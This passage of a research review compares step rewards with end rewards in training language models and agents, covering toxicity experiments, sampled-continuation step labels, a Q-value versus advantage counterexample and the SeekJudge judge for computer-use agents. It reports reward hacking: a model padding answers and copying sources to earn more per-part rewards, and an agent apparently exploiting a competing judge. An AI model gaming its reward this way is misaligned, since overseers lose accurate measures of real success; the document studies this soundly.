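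A second experiment comes closer to isolating the timing. It trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to avoid toxic language, with an automatic classifier instead of people. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence:

reward = toxicity before the sentence − toxicity after it

The sentence rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text, so they set essentially the same goal as the end reward. The toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the end reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also worked faster. The end reward specified the whole goal, so the difference must come from the algorithm's difficulty in assigning credit.

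Sentence rewards can also distort the goal. In the question-answering task, each part without an error earned +1, so longer answers could earn more. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied large parts of its source material.

### Step rewards from sampled continuations

Step labels from people are expensive, so researchers often calculate them from end labels. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, methods such as Math-Shepherd stop a solution after a given step, let the model complete it several times and count how many completions reach the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed after the third step but only two of eight after the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake.

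With eight completions, each rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a tree search to collect such labels at larger scale. The method suits text because a computer can easily restart a solution from any line, whereas a robot would need someone to return the shirt to the exact same half-folded state. In practice, the method also needs automatic checks, because otherwise a person would have to judge all 80 completions.

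The success rate depends on the model that writes the completions. A strong model may repair a mistake and make the faulty step look good, while a weak one may fail after a sound step.

A program can also check the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and uses them to train a reward model that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, and instead checks steps directly with rules. It also notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so this has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

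### Why the success rate itself can mislead

The success rate after a step is the Q-function of the policy μ that writes the completions. Jia and colleagues prove that using it as a step reward can lead to the wrong policy, whereas using the advantage can't. The advantage is the amount by which an action raises the expected return:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

where V^μ(s) is the average return from state s under μ. For any policy π, the advantages along its trajectories add up on average to V(π) − V(μ). Since V(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return.

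Their counterexample has two steps, which can be pictured as solving a maths problem. The solver first chooses method B or C, then carries it out carefully or carelessly. B always succeeds if done carefully and never succeeds if done carelessly. C succeeds two thirds of the time if done carefully and half the time if done carelessly. The policy μ chooses B and is always careless.

| Solution | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
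|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that adds up Q-values chooses C and succeeds only two thirds of the time. Adding Q-values counts the chance of success twice, once at each step. Advantages measure only the change at each step, as the sentence rewards for toxicity do, so their sum is correct.

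The theorem applies to a learner that maximises the sum of the advantages. The first advantage alone is still highest for C, because B is useless to a careless solver. A method that picks the best-scoring step and then moves on would therefore choose C even with exact advantages. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly a policy learns. If μ never solves a problem from some point onwards, every advantage before the last step is 0 there, and the step rewards give no more guidance than the end label.

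### Final-answer checks and computer-use agents

Final-answer checks remain a serious alternative to all these methods. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as an example of learning directly from outcomes. Its success is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without human step labels. But its training relied on problems with checkable answers, and the result doesn't show how much step labels would have added.

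For agents that operate a computer, even the end label is hard to automate. It usually comes from a script that inspects the state of an application after the task. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training such agents, compared these scripts with an AI judge on about 1,000 trajectories. The two disagreed on 71 of them, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from the script and which from the judge agreed with the judge on 48 of those.

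Their own judge, SeekJudge, is a model with 9 billion parameters that summarises each step as text, looks more closely at selected screenshots and then rates the trajectory. It scores the trajectory on seven scales, such as progress and the reliability of the evidence, and sorts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. The reward for a trajectory with N steps is

R = trajectory score + (2/N) · (sum of the step scores)

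The training algorithm compares R across eight attempts at the same task and applies the result equally to every step of an attempt. The step scores therefore make the end label more detailed but don't assign credit to individual steps.

Training with SeekJudge gave an average success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than training with the scripts, across two agents and three types of application, even though the scripts also graded the test. The standard error of this difference is about 1.15 points.

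An ablation tested simpler rewards with one agent on presentation software:

| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Script, pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score and step scores | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores raised success by 5.2 points over the trajectory score alone, but by only 2.9 points over a plain verdict. Success in repeated runs of the same training had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The standard error of any difference in this table is therefore about 2.8 points, which makes the evidence for the step scores weak.

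Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own score as an additional reward. Compared with the standard reward, this changed the success rate by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across the six combinations of agent and application, with an average of −1.6. One possible reason for the lack of average improvement is that the step labels were poor. On a set of difficult trajectories with human labels, SeekJudge found only 33% of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it marked as wrong were wrong. The step scores also rate each action by its class rather than by its advantage, so the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

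Training on a judge's approval can also raise approval more than success. For one of the agents, training with SeekJudge raised the judge's approval rate by 13.7 points and the success rate measured by the scripts by 9.5. Training with a competing judge raised approval by 30.1 points and success by only 5.1. Some of that 25-point gap may be real success that the scripts missed, but its size suggests that the agent learned to exploit the competing judge.

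### Which predictions the experiments test

The toxicity experiment is the most direct test of credit assignment, because the two rewards have the same total. It supports Jia and colleagues' view that the advantage of step labels may come from the limits of algorithms rather than from missing information. But it doesn't test their bound for recorded data, because the model learned from text it generated itself.

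The theory also predicts that end labels are least useful when every step has to succeed and the learner rarely succeeds. The studies on math problems fit this prediction. Uesato and colleagues' model solved 22% of the problems on a single attempt before training, so checking final answers gave it many successes to learn from. Step labels had a clearer advantage on the harder problems that Lightman and colleagues used. But the two studies also used different models and very different numbers of labels. A proper test would vary only the initial success rate.

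None of these experiments varied only the number of human verdicts per response, so they can't show whether extra verdicts help more than extra scores. They also didn't examine how people combine the parts of a response into one judgement, so they don't test the sum model against the peak-end rule.

Human end labels are uncertain. An independent expert judged the 278 difficult trajectories in Wan and colleagues' benchmark and agreed with the final human labels only 81% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the other 19% were random errors or errors that depend on what happened during the task, which are more harmful.
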